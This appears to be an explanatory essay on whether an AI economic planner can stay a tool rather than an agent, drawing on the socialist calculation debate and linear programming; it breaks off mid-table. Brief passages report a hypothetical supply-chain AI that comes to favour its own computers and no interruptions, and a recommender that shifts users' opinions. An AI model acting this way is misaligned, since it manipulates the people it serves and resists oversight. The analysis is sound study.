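# Can an AI plan an economy without becoming an agent?

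## What would it mean for an economic planner not to be an agent?

Economic planning means deciding centrally what an economy will produce and who will get it, rather than leaving both to prices and exchange as a market economy does. Economists have argued for about a century over whether planning can work, in what is known as the socialist calculation debate. Ludwig von Mises held that nobody can work out the cost of capital goods without markets for them. Oskar Lange replied that a planning board could find workable prices by trial and error, and Friedrich Hayek objected that the knowledge such a board needs is scattered and partly unspoken. Artificial intelligence (AI) has reopened the debate. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that limits on computation might no longer constrain a very capable AI, and that advanced AI tools could then offer a society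 a range of policy options to choose from.

A tool in this sense only calculates. People supply the figures, read the answer and decide what to do. The opposing view is that nobody can supply good enough figures about what people want, so any useful planner must find this out for itself and will end up influencing the people it plans for. Testing that view requires being clear about what the planner is and what would count as acting.

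### The optimizer and the planner around it

A toy economy has 100 tonnes of steel and 80,000 hours of labour. A crate of bicycles takes 1 tonne and 2,000 hours, and a crate of stoves takes 2 tonnes and 1,000 hours. If people value a crate of either equally, a computer can search the feasible combinations and report that the best plan is 20 crates of bicycles and 40 of stoves, which uses up all the steel and labour. If people instead value a crate of stoves three times as highly as a crate of bicycles, the best plan becomes 50 crates of stoves and no bicycles, even though the stocks and techniques haven't changed. The new plan scores 150, against 140 for the old one.

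A real economy has millions of products, but the problem keeps the same form: choose the quantities $x$ that maximise $U(x)$, subject to $Ax \le r$ and $x \ge 0$. Here $A$ holds the techniques (how much of each input a unit of each product takes) and $r$ holds the stocks. The inequalities are the *constraints*, which determine which plans are possible. The function $U$ is the *objective*, which gives each plan a score. The *optimizer* is the procedure that searches the possible plans and returns the one with the best score. The *planner* is the whole arrangement that gets goods to people. It consists of the optimizer, the channels that bring in its data, and the people or machines that carry out its plans.

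Data channels matter more than they appear to in the toy model. In the simulations in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026), the planner receives a demand signal with random error, plus a correction from local information, and never observes true demand. In a real economy, somebody has to decide what such a signal should measure and then measure it.

### What counts as an agent

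The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent, in the broadest sense, as a being with the capacity to act, but this leaves open what acting is. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of AI systems that work with some independence, notes that no definition is widely accepted. It looks for four properties, each a matter of degree: working out how to reach a goal without exact instructions, affecting the world with little human mediation, behaving as if pursuing an objective, and making and executing long plans. The toy optimizer does work out for itself how to reach the best score, but it affects the world only through the people who read its output.

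Biologists and philosophers usually define agency as the capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, according to *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) requires the steering to hold up against obstacles and leaves aside what, if anything, the system feels. Its example is a chess program, which moves reliably toward checkmate whatever the opponent does. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) focuses on preference between outcomes in the environment, so it counts a chess program as goal-directed but not a model that merely predicts human text. The optimizer might pass this preference test, since it ranks plans by what they would yield, but it does not steer. If a bridge collapses and the steel never arrives, the optimizer does nothing until somebody runs it again with new figures. The planner around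 it does steer, because each month it compares deliveries with the plan and issues new orders until the stoves arrive.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a sharper test. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose a different price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit and block a pipe would stay as it is if the pipe were wider.

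An experiment with a mouse can test this idea. The mouse starts in the middle of three squares and goes left or right. Ice makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The experimenter moves the cheese or changes the ice, lets the mouse learn about the change over repeated trials, and checks whether its rule for choosing changes too. The experimenter can also make whether the mouse eats independent of where it ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it wanted to reach a particular square only to get the cheese.

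The toy optimizer is a borderline case. Suppose a new furnace halves the steel needed for a stove, so that making 80 crates of stoves becomes the best plan (with both kinds of crate again valued equally). The optimizer returns the old plan until somebody updates the table of techniques. It then returns the new plan, but only the person who updated the table has adapted, because the rule that turns tables into plans is the same. Kenton and colleagues reason similarly about a thermostat. If the heater were rewired to cool the room, the thermostat would carry on as before, so it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. By the same reasoning, an optimizer with a fixed table is not an agent, but an optimizer combined with a routine that re-estimates the table from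 every month's deliveries probably is.

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List builds on earlier work with Philip Pettit to give three minimal conditions for agency: an agent has states that represent how things are, states that encode how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on its environment on the basis of both. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) reports that the original version of this account treats the conditions as necessary and jointly sufficient. The optimizer meets the first two on a generous reading, with its tables as representations and its objective as a goal, but it lacks the capacity to act. The planner meets all three. List counts firms and whole states as agents because social scientists cannot explain their behaviour without ascribing beliefs and goals to them. By that standard, a planning ministry would be an agent even if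 it used no computers.

Building the planner from harmless parts does not obviously help either. Kenton and colleagues point out that components that are not agents can together form an agent. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "group agency" for a "super-agent" that emerges when many AI agents interact.

The definitions classify simple devices differently. A thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees even when somebody opens a window, so it appears to steer despite an obstacle. Yet *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) classes it as a "delegated system", because it compares the temperature with a setpoint and never revises anything. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) likewise says most people would not consider it an agent, because it cannot evaluate alternatives. A route finder,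 by contrast, evaluates many alternatives but does not move the car.

List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, classes route planners and chess computers as narrow AI. He sees no need to ascribe choice to a chess computer, because one can describe it just as well as a fixed function from positions to moves. So for him, talk of agency adds nothing to the explanation of a chess program, which Grey and Segerie use as their model of agency. The same dispute applies to the optimizer, which is a route planner on an enormous scale. That scale might matter, since List accepts the language of choice when a system is too complex for any other explanation to be practicable. Running the optimizer only on request would not be enough to stop it from being an agent. A self-driving car also waits for a destination, and on his account its agency is merely dormant until then.

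Abel and colleagues doubt that studying the device more closely can settle such cases, because any verdict depends on prior choices about where the system's boundary runs, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful and which changes count as adaptation. Their argument is philosophical, without a formal proof, but *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) gives an example. The procedure of Kenton and colleagues finds an agent in a causal model written with separate variables for mechanisms, but none in essentially the same model written without them. This is less of a problem for economic planning than it sounds, because one can state the boundary. The practical question is which part of the planner chooses actions for their effects on the world, in pursuit of a goal, and to what extent. Agency in this sense comes in degrees. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025)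 starts from the same causal definition and also grades agency, and one of its scales runs from reactive through stateful to epistemic action.

### When an objective is good enough

An objective is *adequate* if the people concerned would accept its best-scoring plan over the available alternatives, within a stated margin. Requiring a perfect objective would rule out planning from the start, because no formula will capture exactly what millions of people want.

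The definition is about the best-scoring plan because the optimizer returns that plan. A formula can rank ordinary plans sensibly and still misjudge the extreme plans that the search ends up with. Valuing every crate of stoves at three does little harm in a choice between 30 crates and 31. At 50 crates, when nobody has a bicycle and some kitchens may have two stoves, the formula still values another crate of stoves at three.

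The margin exists because figures on stocks and wants always contain errors. If 19 crates of bicycles would have served people slightly better than 20, the objective has not failed in any way that matters. But somebody has to decide beforehand what counts as failure (a loss of more than 2 percent, say, or any household without heat), because otherwise defenders and critics can judge any miss however they like.

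A planner has to be compared with real alternatives. Markets allocate by ability to pay, as *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* objects, and they respond to wants that advertising has heavily influenced. A planner that falls short of the ideal may still do better than such markets, or worse. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* says a fair test must not give either the planner or the market the true state of the economy while the other has to discover it. Wants and techniques also change while the system runs, so an objective that was adequate at first may be inadequate months later.

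A remaining difficulty is that the definition relies on what people would accept, which a plan may change. After ten years with stoves and no bicycles, people may sincerely approve of the arrangement, and it is not obvious whether their approval counts in its favour.

### Four grades of involvement

A planner can be more or less involved with the people it plans for:

- A *passive* planner uses only the data it is given. It works from last year's sales records and warehouse counts.
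- An *asking* planner chooses what to ask. It notices that its figures on stoves are weak for mountain villages and sends those households a questionnaire.
- A *probing* planner acts in order to learn. It ships extra bicycles to three towns and none to three similar towns, and watches how many people ride them.
- A *steering* planner acts in order to change what people want or do. It promotes one standard stove until households stop wanting the other models, which are harder to supply.

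The same shipment of bicycles could be probing or steering, depending on why the planner sends it. The mouse experiment suggests asking whether the planner would still send the bicycles if they yielded the same information but had no effect on anyone's tastes. If it would, the purpose was to learn. If it would send something else, the change in tastes was part of the reason.

These grades describe the planner as a whole, and the optimizer inside it may have a lower grade. Officials could run the bicycle trial themselves and type in the results, leaving the software as passive as before. Proposals for non-agentic AI, such as the one in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, aim for this general kind of separation. The grades also let us state how much agency an argument shows to be necessary. For example, a planner that must send out questionnaires needs much less agency than one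 that must reshape demand.

### The argument step by step

One route from tool to agent runs through commercial pressure. Grey and Segerie argue that tools evolve toward agency because buyers want outcomes and not advice. They describe a supply-chain AI that comes to favour backup suppliers, its own dedicated computers and no interruptions, simply because these help it keep goods moving. Builders who wanted only a tool could in principle resist that pressure. The argument from knowledge is more troubling, since it would apply to them as well:

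1. Nobody can write an adequate objective in advance, because much of what it needs is dispersed, unspoken or not yet formed.
2. Only gathering more information can fill the gaps.
3. Gathering that information requires action in the economy, beyond reading records.
4. Action on people changes what they want or do.
5. An optimizer can raise its score through that change, so a planner that acts to learn ends up steering.

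The argument can partly succeed. If the gaps are real but questions can fill them, the result is an asking planner. If only trials can fill them, but the trials don't change people much, the result is a probing planner, which is a fairly modest kind of agent.

Economic theory and the record of past planning bear on whether anyone can write the objective in advance. Hayek claimed, in the words of *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026), that the necessary knowledge is "never available in its totality to any single mind". This may be true without settling the question, because an adequate objective does not need all of that knowledge. The answer depends on how large the gaps are and how much they damage the plan. Whether information can fill them depends partly on how well statistical models predict people's choices from records and their answers to questions, and partly on whether the missing preferences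 exist yet.

Whether a planner needs to act is a question for control theory, which is the mathematics of regulating a system while learning how it behaves, and for the economics of experiments. It also matters who acts, since shops and households constantly try new things and a planner might learn by watching them. Whether action changes people is a question for behavioural experiments and field data, and the size of the effect matters as much as its existence.

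Showing that an optimizer can gain from the change requires an analysis of its incentives, and Kenton and colleagues show how easily such a gain can be missed. Earlier researchers had proposed a content recommender that maximises the clicks predicted by a model of the user, rather than actual clicks, and concluded that it would have no incentive to shift the user's opinions. That holds only if the predictions do not depend on how people respond to being influenced. If engineers fit the model to past click data, as they commonly do, then a change in how recommendations sway people changes the predictions, and therefore what the system recommends. By the causal test, the recommender is then influencing its users in a goal-directed way. An optimizer that scores production plans with a model of households could be in the same position if the model is fitted to how households responded to earlier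 plans.

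## What did the calculation debate show about what a planner can know?

The socialist calculation debate was mostly about how to make things without waste once somebody has decided what to make. People who doubt that anyone can write an adequate objective in advance usually appeal to this debate. But the critics of planning made at least four claims about what planners cannot know, and not all of them concern what people want.

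### Mises and the railway

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, Mises (1920) imagined a society that owns all its means of production in common. People receive coupons for consumer goods and can trade those goods with each other, so cigars still have an exchange rate against cigarettes, and the authorities can see which goods people want more of. Coal, factories and machine tools are never exchanged, so they have no prices. A new railway would reduce the resources needed for some transport, but building it would use iron, coal, machines and many kinds of labour. Mises argued that without a common unit for comparing these, the authorities cannot tell whether the railway would save more than it uses, or which of several routes to build.

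Mises conceded that a planner could know what people need. "The administration may know exactly what goods are most urgently needed," he wrote, and nobody needs arithmetic to decide between 1,000 hectolitres of wine and 500 of oil. The difficulty is choosing among methods of production. He also conceded that an economy in which the same events recurred forever could do without calculation, at least if it started from the pattern a market had left behind.

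Optimization gives a fairly direct answer to the railway problem. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich, a pioneer of such methods, showed that solving for the best plan also yields a *shadow price* for each scarce input, which is how much the best score would rise if one more unit were available. In the toy economy of bicycles and stoves, where a crate of either counts for 1 point, an extra tonne of steel raises the best score by a third of a point, and so does an extra 1,000 hours of labour. Planners can therefore compare a method that saves steel with one that saves labour. Mises came close to this idea. He allowed that planners might value a machine by working out which needs would go unmet without it, but he thought they could not express the result in a single unit. With an objective, they can express it in points of score.

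Shadow prices are only as good as the objective. If people value stoves three times as highly as bicycles, an extra tonne of steel is worth 1.5 points and an extra hour of labour is worth nothing, because the best plan (50 crates of stoves) leaves 30,000 hours idle. A planner that misjudged what people want would also misjudge the value of its steel and labour. Mises treated the ends as the easy part, but an optimizer can't value anything until it has them.

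His concession was also smaller than it looks. He held that judgements of value rank things without measuring them, and that one person's valuations become comparable with another's only through exchange. So even authorities who knew what was most urgent would lack a formula for measuring and combining everybody's wants.

### Lange's board and Hayek's objection

Before Mises wrote, economists had shown that simultaneous equations could describe the equilibrium of a socialist economy. As Lange recalled in *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Hayek and Lionel Robbins objected that nobody could solve thousands of such equations in practice. In *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936), Lange proposed a way to avoid solving them.

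*Calculation, Complexity And Planning* (Cottrell and Cockshott, 1993), by an economist and a computer scientist who defend planning, sets out how Lange's scheme works. A planning board announces a price for every means of production. Managers use the combination of inputs with the lowest average cost, and they expand output until one more unit costs as much to make as it sells for. Shoppers and workers choose freely at the prices and wages they face. The board raises the price of steel if it runs short and lowers it if it piles up. Repeating these adjustments often enough should balance supply and demand, although the board has to experiment with real prices to get there. Hayek would still have called this planning, because his definition, in the essay excerpted in Mises Daily's *Socialist Calculation*, covers authorities who prescribe quantities, methods or prices.

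Lange's board needs no written objective for consumer goods, because it learns what shoppers want from shortages and surpluses. But the board also sets the rate of investment and the volume of public goods, as Jacek Kochanowicz notes in his introduction to a 1990 edition of Mises's essay. Shortages and surpluses in shops don't show how much people want parks or a higher standard of living in twenty years.

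Hayek came to think that the equations distracted from the problem of getting the data that go into them. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) granted that if someone had all the relevant information about preferences and means, the remaining problem would be "purely one of logic", but argued that no single mind ever has it. A shipper, for example, knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a manager knows of an idle machine or of spare stock that could cover an interruption in supply. A central board would have to rely on statistics, which lump together items that differ in location and quality, and these differences may be what matters for the decision. In his view, prices avoid this problem because people can act on them while knowing very little. When tin becomes scarcer, its price rises, and its users economise on it without needing to know whether a mine has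 closed or somebody has found a new use for it.

These examples are all about means. Hayek did mention "ends whose relative importance only these individuals know", but he offered no comparable example of a consumer. In a 1968 lecture, "Competition as a Discovery Procedure", he made the much stronger claim that competition brings out facts that nobody would otherwise know, including which things are worth producing at all. A planner that gathered everything people know would still lack whatever nobody had discovered yet.

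### Lange's computer and Lavoie's rereading

By 1967 Lange thought technology had made the whole argument obsolete. He said that if he were rewriting his old essay, he would answer Hayek and Robbins with "so what's the trouble?" and put the equations on a computer, which would solve them in less than a second. He saw the market as a slow computing device from before the electronic age.

In Lange's 1936 scheme, shoppers took part in the trial and error themselves. A computer that runs the same procedure internally needs equations for how shoppers would respond to each price, so somebody must already know what the planning board used to learn from shoppers. Lange seems to have partly recognized this, since he wanted the actual market to confirm the computer's forecasts. He also conceded that investment creates wants, because the television industry creates the demand for television sets and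 "not the other way round". For long-term planning, he simply told planners to set an objective, and suggested the growth of national income as an example.

Don Lavoie's *Rivalry and Central Planning* (1985) rejected what had been the standard account for decades, that Lange had won the debate. In that account, Mises had claimed that socialist calculation was impossible, Hayek had retreated to calling it impractical, and Lange had answered Hayek with trial and error. Cottrell and Cockshott, who disagree with Lavoie, summarise him as arguing that the two sides had talked past each other. Lange asked whether planners could find an equilibrium for a given set of techniques and tastes. Mises and Hayek, like Israel Kirzner after them in his theory of the alert entrepreneur, cared about how an economy adjusts and makes discoveries while techniques and tastes keep changing. On this reading, planners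 could not set up the equations in the first place, so the number of equations was never the issue. Lavoie even faulted Hayek for mentioning the thousands of equations, because this encouraged people to think that better computers might settle the matter.

Lavoie's distinction is useful but a little coarse. Planners might fail to set up the equations because the figures arrive too late, because nobody can put the relevant knowledge into words, or because the knowledge does not exist yet. These obstacles call for different remedies:

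| Claim | Means or ends? | Does more computing power answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| The sums are too large | Means, since the sums start from an objective | Mostly, though fixed costs remain hard to handle |
| Nobody can collect the data in time | Both | Largely, if people can report the facts and do so honestly |
| People cannot state some of what they know | Both | Not by itself, because the planner needs evidence other than statements |
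| Some knowledge does not exist until people choose with something at stake | Both | No, because there is nothing yet to compute with |

### How large are the sums?

Cottrell and Cockshott wanted planners to measure costs in hours of labour. The labour value of a product is the labour spent on it directly plus the labour that went into its inputs. For all products together, this is $v = \lambda + Av$, where $v$ lists the labour values, $\lambda$ the direct labour per unit, and $A$ the inputs per unit. Suppose a tonne of steel takes 1,000 hours of labour to make, counting its inputs. A crate of bicycles that needs 1 tonne of steel and 2,000 hours of direct labour then has a labour value of 3,000 hours, as does a crate of stoves that needs 2 tonnes of steel and 1,000 hours of direct labour.

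An economy like the Soviet one has about 10 million products. By one estimate, a supercomputer of the mid-1980s would have taken about 1.5 million years to solve the equations by the textbook method. Starting with a guess and improving it in 20 rounds would cut this to about 3 years. Most products need few direct inputs, which shortens the calculation further. With 100 inputs per product instead of a possible 10 million, it would take 17 minutes. The calculation gives the total output of every product, including steel and electricity, that a chosen list of final goods requires.

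The statistician Cosma Shalizi replied to an earlier version of this argument in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012). The fast method adds up the inputs needed for a list of outputs that somebody has already chosen, and it assumes one fixed way of making each product. Choosing the list and the methods is the hard part. Telling every factory to use the most efficient method doesn't help. Unless one method uses less of every input, which one is most efficient depends on how much each input is worth. Cockshott had openly left out the choice of outputs in *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*: "We do not concern ourselves with how these plan requirements are arrived at."

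Choosing the outputs and methods together takes linear programming, the kind of optimization that the toy economy uses. Shalizi had estimated its cost in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012). For $n$ variables and $m$ constraints, with a tolerated error of $\epsilon$, the best guarantee he knew of was a number of steps proportional to

$$(m+n)^{3/2}\, n^2 \log(1/\epsilon).$$

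The time needed to compute a plan grows roughly as $n^{3.5}$, where $n$ is the number of variables, so a problem a thousand times larger takes about 30 billion times as long. Shalizi generously supposed that a desktop computer could handle 12 million variables, one for each Soviet product in a 1983 count, in one second. But a plan has to treat a coat in Smolensk and a coat in Moscow as different goods, because someone in Moscow can't use a coat that is in Smolensk. With a thousand locations, the one second becomes about a thousand years. Accepting a rougher answer barely helps, since tolerating an error of 10 percent instead of 1 percent only halves the work. Computing prices and leaving the quantities to firms doesn't help either, because as far as anyone knew, finding the best prices was just as hard.

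Better algorithms have since weakened this estimate a lot. *Crisis without Collapse* (Ova, 2026) cites a 2019 method whose running time grows roughly as $n^{2.37}$. At a billion billion operations per second, which the largest supercomputers can manage, a problem with 10 billion variables would take about six days, whereas the older exponent gives about 3 billion years. These figures aren't forecasts, because they ignore constant factors that can be large in practice. Still, the size of a linear program is not a sound basis for a case against planning.

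Fixed costs are a better reason for doubt. In one of Shalizi's examples, a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and most of its fuel however few people are on board, so a half-full flight costs more than half as much as a full one. Such costs make the planning problem nonlinear, and no known algorithm is guaranteed to find the best plan in a reasonable time. But a plan can be good enough without being the best, and Ova himself points out that markets do not find the best one either. How good a plan a computer could find for a real economy with fixed costs is an open question about means.

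### Data that people could report

Hayek's complaint that statistics lump different things together made sense when clerks added up paper forms, but a modern database can give each machine and each coat its own row. Much of what he called knowledge of time and place is also easy to state. The manager who knows about the idle machine could report it in a few words, given someone to tell and a quick way to tell them. Cottrell and Cockshott proposed a national network of cheap personal computers with a spreadsheet for each enterprise, together with universal product codes, which was ambitious in 1993 but would be unremarkable now.

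They also had a way for planners to learn what consumers want. Workers receive labour tokens for the hours they put in and spend them on consumer goods, and shops set prices at which the goods just sell out. Suppose a crate of bicycles and a crate of stoves each take 3,000 hours to make, but the bicycles sell out at 3,600 tokens a crate and the stoves only at 2,400. The planners then move labour from stoves to bicycles, without needing to survey consumers or assign a weight to bicycles.

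Mises objected to labour accounting because it ignores scarce materials. The two crates take the same amount of labour, yet the stoves use twice as much ore. Cottrell and Cockshott call this objection a double standard, since Mises admitted that money prices have defects too and still found them good enough for practical purposes. That seems a fair reply to the claim that calculation without prices is "impossible". It doesn't show that labour values measure cost well, which is again a question about means.

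A faster network doesn't stop people from lying to the planner. Factory managers have a reason to understate their capacity if they expect the plan to demand all they can produce, and villages that want more stoves have a reason to exaggerate their need. Shalizi says there is "no good mathematical way of dealing with" lies about resources and capacities. Purchases with tokens are less prone to this problem, because people would have to spend tokens on bicycles to exaggerate how much they want them.

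### Knowledge that people cannot state

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this *tacit knowledge* and summarized it as "we can know more than we can tell". His *Personal Knowledge* (1958) describes a machine for blowing light bulbs that a Hungarian factory had imported. It failed for a year to produce a single flawless bulb, while an identical machine was working well in Germany. The German operators evidently had a skill that did not come with the machine.

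Wants can be tacit in the same way. Someone shopping for a chair may reject five and buy the sixth without being able to say what was wrong with the others. The preference is real and may be stable, but a questionnaire about seat height and cushioning would miss it.

Hayek makes this point better in a 1952 passage, reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2022), than in his 1945 essay, which is often cited for it. The essay's idle machine and half-empty steamer are not good examples. The 1952 passage describes a merchant's knowledge as the kind that nobody can formulate in general propositions or acquire once and for all. Part of that knowledge may be a technique for finding out the circumstances in a particular trade.

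This is a strong argument against planners who want to write everything down, but a weaker one against planning itself. A planner can order light bulbs without knowing how to blow them, if it leaves the skill with the operators and learns how many bulbs they make. It can also learn about the chair from the shopper's decision to keep it. Some people now argue that AI can pick up much tacit knowledge from records of what people do. Even without AI, people's choices may reveal wants they cannot describe, if the things they would choose are on offer.

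### Knowledge that does not exist yet

Lange's television sets are a different case because, before anyone had seen television, no survey or purchase record showed how many hours of work people would trade for a set, and it would be odd to say that they secretly knew. Even with familiar goods, people often find out what they prefer only when they have to give something up. Shalizi similarly argues that even when everybody votes for a plan, they are guessing what they want and what it will be like to get it, so they may dislike the result even if the planners carry it out perfectly.

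Techniques can also be missing in this sense, and Cottrell and Cockshott have a reasonable answer to this problem. They would set aside a share of society's labour for experiments with new processes and products. Two or more agencies would fund the experiments, so that an inventor turned down by one could try another. Successful processes and products would then enter the regular plan. Cottrell and Cockshott see no reason why only capitalists could do this, and call the contrary view a "mysticism of the entrepreneur".

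Their answer works less well for an objective written in advance. Trying out a new product may show how much people want it, but only after the planners have made and offered it, and by then the plan has helped to form the want. This matters much more for some goods than for others. Households know they will want heat next winter, and a planner can rely on that, but they know much less about what they would give up for an appliance that nobody has built.

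### Ova's dilemma

Ova sums up much of this debate by arguing that any central replacement for market prices fails in at least one of two ways. Either the planner cannot solve the planning problem exactly before its data go stale, or it cannot get truthful inputs. He argues that people reveal their preferences and costs only when they choose under a binding budget, which he takes to require prices. Faster algorithms weaken only the first objection, because they still depend on the figures people supply.

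Ova first argues that a planner cannot get reliable inputs from reports that villages make for free. If a village gets more stoves by saying that it needs more, every village will exaggerate and the reports will be uninformative. If the planner charges villages for their claims, it has reinvented prices. Ova adds that people do not have some of the relevant knowledge until they choose under a real constraint, so even an honest survey would miss it. He thinks AI does not help, because a planning model would learn from records of market choices, and abolishing the market would stop new records from being made.

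Ova, an independent researcher, acknowledges that most of his propositions are known results or close to them. He calls the point about AI planners "an argument, not a theorem". He says it would be refuted by a working mechanism that elicits true preferences and costs without binding budgets, but he knows of no candidate.

The older theorems that he relies on are solid, but they apply to markets as much as to planners. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, under fairly general conditions, no rules for trade between even one buyer and one seller with private valuations can be fully efficient, voluntary, proof against lying and free of outside subsidy all at once. The theorem rules out a perfect mechanism but doesn't show which imperfect one does better.

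A planner can also keep binding budgets for consumers without keeping markets in steel. Mises's comrades had a limited number of coupons, Lange's shoppers had wages, and Cottrell and Cockshott's workers have labour tokens. Shalizi says he cannot see how exchanging tokens for goods differs from a market. If he is right, Cottrell and Cockshott's planner would keep receiving the kind of data that Ova says it would lose. Ova accepts that Lange's planner would keep this data, because he counts Lange's scheme as retaining the price mechanism, but he does not accept the same for Cottrell and Cockshott. His dilemma is therefore strongest against a planner that stops people from choosing what to buy. If the planner runs the factories but lets people shop, the main remaining problem is whether factory managers are honest, and a further one is how to account for ends that nobody buys individually.

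Those ends were missing from the market's data too. Mises gave the example of a waterworks that would spoil a waterfall, whose beauty has no price except perhaps through lost tourism. He thought people could weigh that beauty directly against the water. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* describes a similar gap inside software firms, where nothing like prices gathers what different employees know about a product's possible harms. An optimizer can't weigh the waterfall's beauty unless somebody includes it in the objective or the constraints.

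### Which claims reach the objective?

Planners need an objective before they can start calculating, so the difficulty of writing an adequate one doesn't depend on the size of the calculation. Kantorovich tried to get round this difficulty by fixing the proportions of the final goods in advance, say three nappies to every towel, and maximising the number of such bundles. As Shalizi observes, somebody still has to choose the proportions. No human planner could do that for every good at every place and date without making up most of the figures.

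Slow data collection does affect the objective, but better records and ordinary shopping can solve much of that problem. Tacit wants give a planner reason to trust people's choices more than questionnaires, and to expect trouble where people have no choices to make, as with the waterfall or the rate of investment. The claim that some wants do not exist until people choose is the most fundamental of the four, because it would apply even to a planner with unlimited computing power and perfectly honest citizens. It is also the hardest to assess from this debate, because neither side measured how much of what people want is still unformed when the planners have to decide.

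## What must an objective for a whole economy contain, and how much do errors in it matter?

Kantorovich's approach to planning began in the late 1930s, when the laboratory of the Soviet Plywood Trust asked him how to divide five kinds of wood among eight peeling machines that worked at different speeds. The trust wanted as much peeled wood as possible, but in fixed shares: 10 percent of the first kind, 12 of the second, 28 of the third, 36 of the fourth and 14 of the fifth. His 1939 booklet, translated as *Mathematical Methods of Organizing and Planning Production* (Kantorovich, 1960), set this up as what is now called a *linear program*, in which the objective and the constraints are all weighted sums of the unknowns.

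The unknowns, or *variables*, are the fractions $h_{ik}$ of the working day that machine $i$ spends on wood $k$. If machine $i$ peels $a_{ik}$ units of that wood in a full day, and $p_k$ is the wood's required share, the problem is to

$$\text{maximise } z \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i a_{ik}h_{ik} \ge p_k z, \quad \sum_k h_{ik} = 1, \quad h_{ik} \ge 0.$$

So $z$ measures how much wood comes out in the required mix. Standard methods of the time would have required solving up to millions of systems of equations. Kantorovich instead looked for one number for each type of wood, its "resolving multiplier", such that each machine should work only on the woods for which its speed times the multiplier is highest. This took a few hours of calculation. The resulting plan yielded 5 percent more than giving every machine the same mix of woods.

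These multipliers behave like prices. Machine 1 can peel 4 units of the first wood in a day or 16.5 of the fifth. Gardner (1990), in *L. V. Kantorovich*, gives the multipliers for these woods as 0.368 and 0.097, so a day on the first wood is worth 1.47 and a day on the fifth is worth 1.60. Machine 1 should therefore leave the first wood to other machines. The multipliers make a unit of the first wood worth nearly four of the fifth, a ratio Kantorovich derived from the machines' speeds and the required shares without being given it in advance.

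The shares can come from very different sources. In Kantorovich's simplest example, a metal item consists of two parts, and reassigning seven machines raises the day's output from 77 complete items to 86. The proportion of one part to the other is a technical fact, because each is useless without the other. The plywood shares were instead an instruction, and Gardner remarks that some idea of value presumably lay behind them but was not the engineers' concern.

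### From one factory to the economy

Gardner sketches how the method would extend to a whole economy. Factories replace machines, final goods replace woods, and the objective becomes

$$u(x) = \min(k_1x_1, \dots, k_nx_n),$$

where the numbers $k_i$ encode the desired proportions. As with the nappies and towels, the score is the number of complete bundles. A best plan with supporting prices exists if the set of possible outputs is bounded and convex, which means that any mixture of two feasible plans is also feasible. Gardner found no explicit statement of this theorem in Kantorovich's own work. Fixed costs, like those of the half-full flight to Novosibirsk, break the convexity. Koopmans (1975), in *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses*, the lecture he gave on sharing the Nobel Prize with Kantorovich, called such cases the "most conspicuous limitation" of these models.

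The bundle also has to specify who should get which goods. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (Samothrakis, 2020) proposes planning only necessities and leaving other goods to the market. It groups citizens into consumption profiles, each listing the goods its members should get. The plan delivers some fraction of the target for each good in each profile, and its score for meeting needs is the lowest of these fractions. If everyone gets all their rice but one group gets only 60 percent of its heating, the score is 0.6. Harmful side effects, such as carbon from meat and milk production, go into a separate weighted total. In simulations, an ordinary computer could handle 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final goods.

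This objective covers both how many goods there are and who gets them. But a 40 percent shortage of shoe polish lowers the score as much as a 40 percent shortage of heating. Samothrakis suggests finding out from citizens how much each target matters to them, which brings back the weights that the bundles were supposed to replace. Somebody also has to decide how much rice a given amount of carbon is worth.

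People care about their work too. In *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, Albert and Hahnel consider a planning system in which citizens vote on an objective that includes kinds of work as well as final goods. They argue that central planning would still supply too few jobs in which workers manage themselves. A plan also has to divide resources between the present and the future. Koopmans notes that a single enterprise can minimise costs or maximise profit, but that long-run growth has no equally obvious objective. Economists who study growth try several objectives and look at the future each would lead to.

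The Soviet Union never tested a full plan of this kind. Katsenelinboigen, who worked on these methods there for fifteen years, concluded in *Mathematical Economics in the Soviet Union* (1986) that they had no significant effect on the economy. He mostly blamed leaders who would not share power and a system that gave people little personal interest in efficiency. The Soviet experience is therefore weak evidence about whether a well-chosen objective would have worked.

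### A two-good economy

As with the bicycles and stoves, changing the objective can change both the plan and the shadow prices. A second example makes it easier to see what an error costs. An economy has 120 hours of labour and 100 units of material. One unit of good A takes 1 hour and 1 unit of material, and one unit of good B takes 2 hours and 1 unit of material. If $A$ and $B$ stand for the quantities, the constraints are

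$$A + 2B \le 120, \qquad A + B \le 100.$$

The objective gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of $w$, so the score is $A + wB$. This table compares five feasible plans under two weights, and under a different formula, the square root of $A$ times $B$:

| Plan | Score if $w = 1.9$ | Score if $w = 2.1$ | $\sqrt{AB}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 A, 0 B | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 80 A, 20 B | **118** | 122 | 40 |
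| 60 A, 30 B | 117 | 123 | **42.4** |
| 40 A, 40 B | 116 | 124 | 40 |
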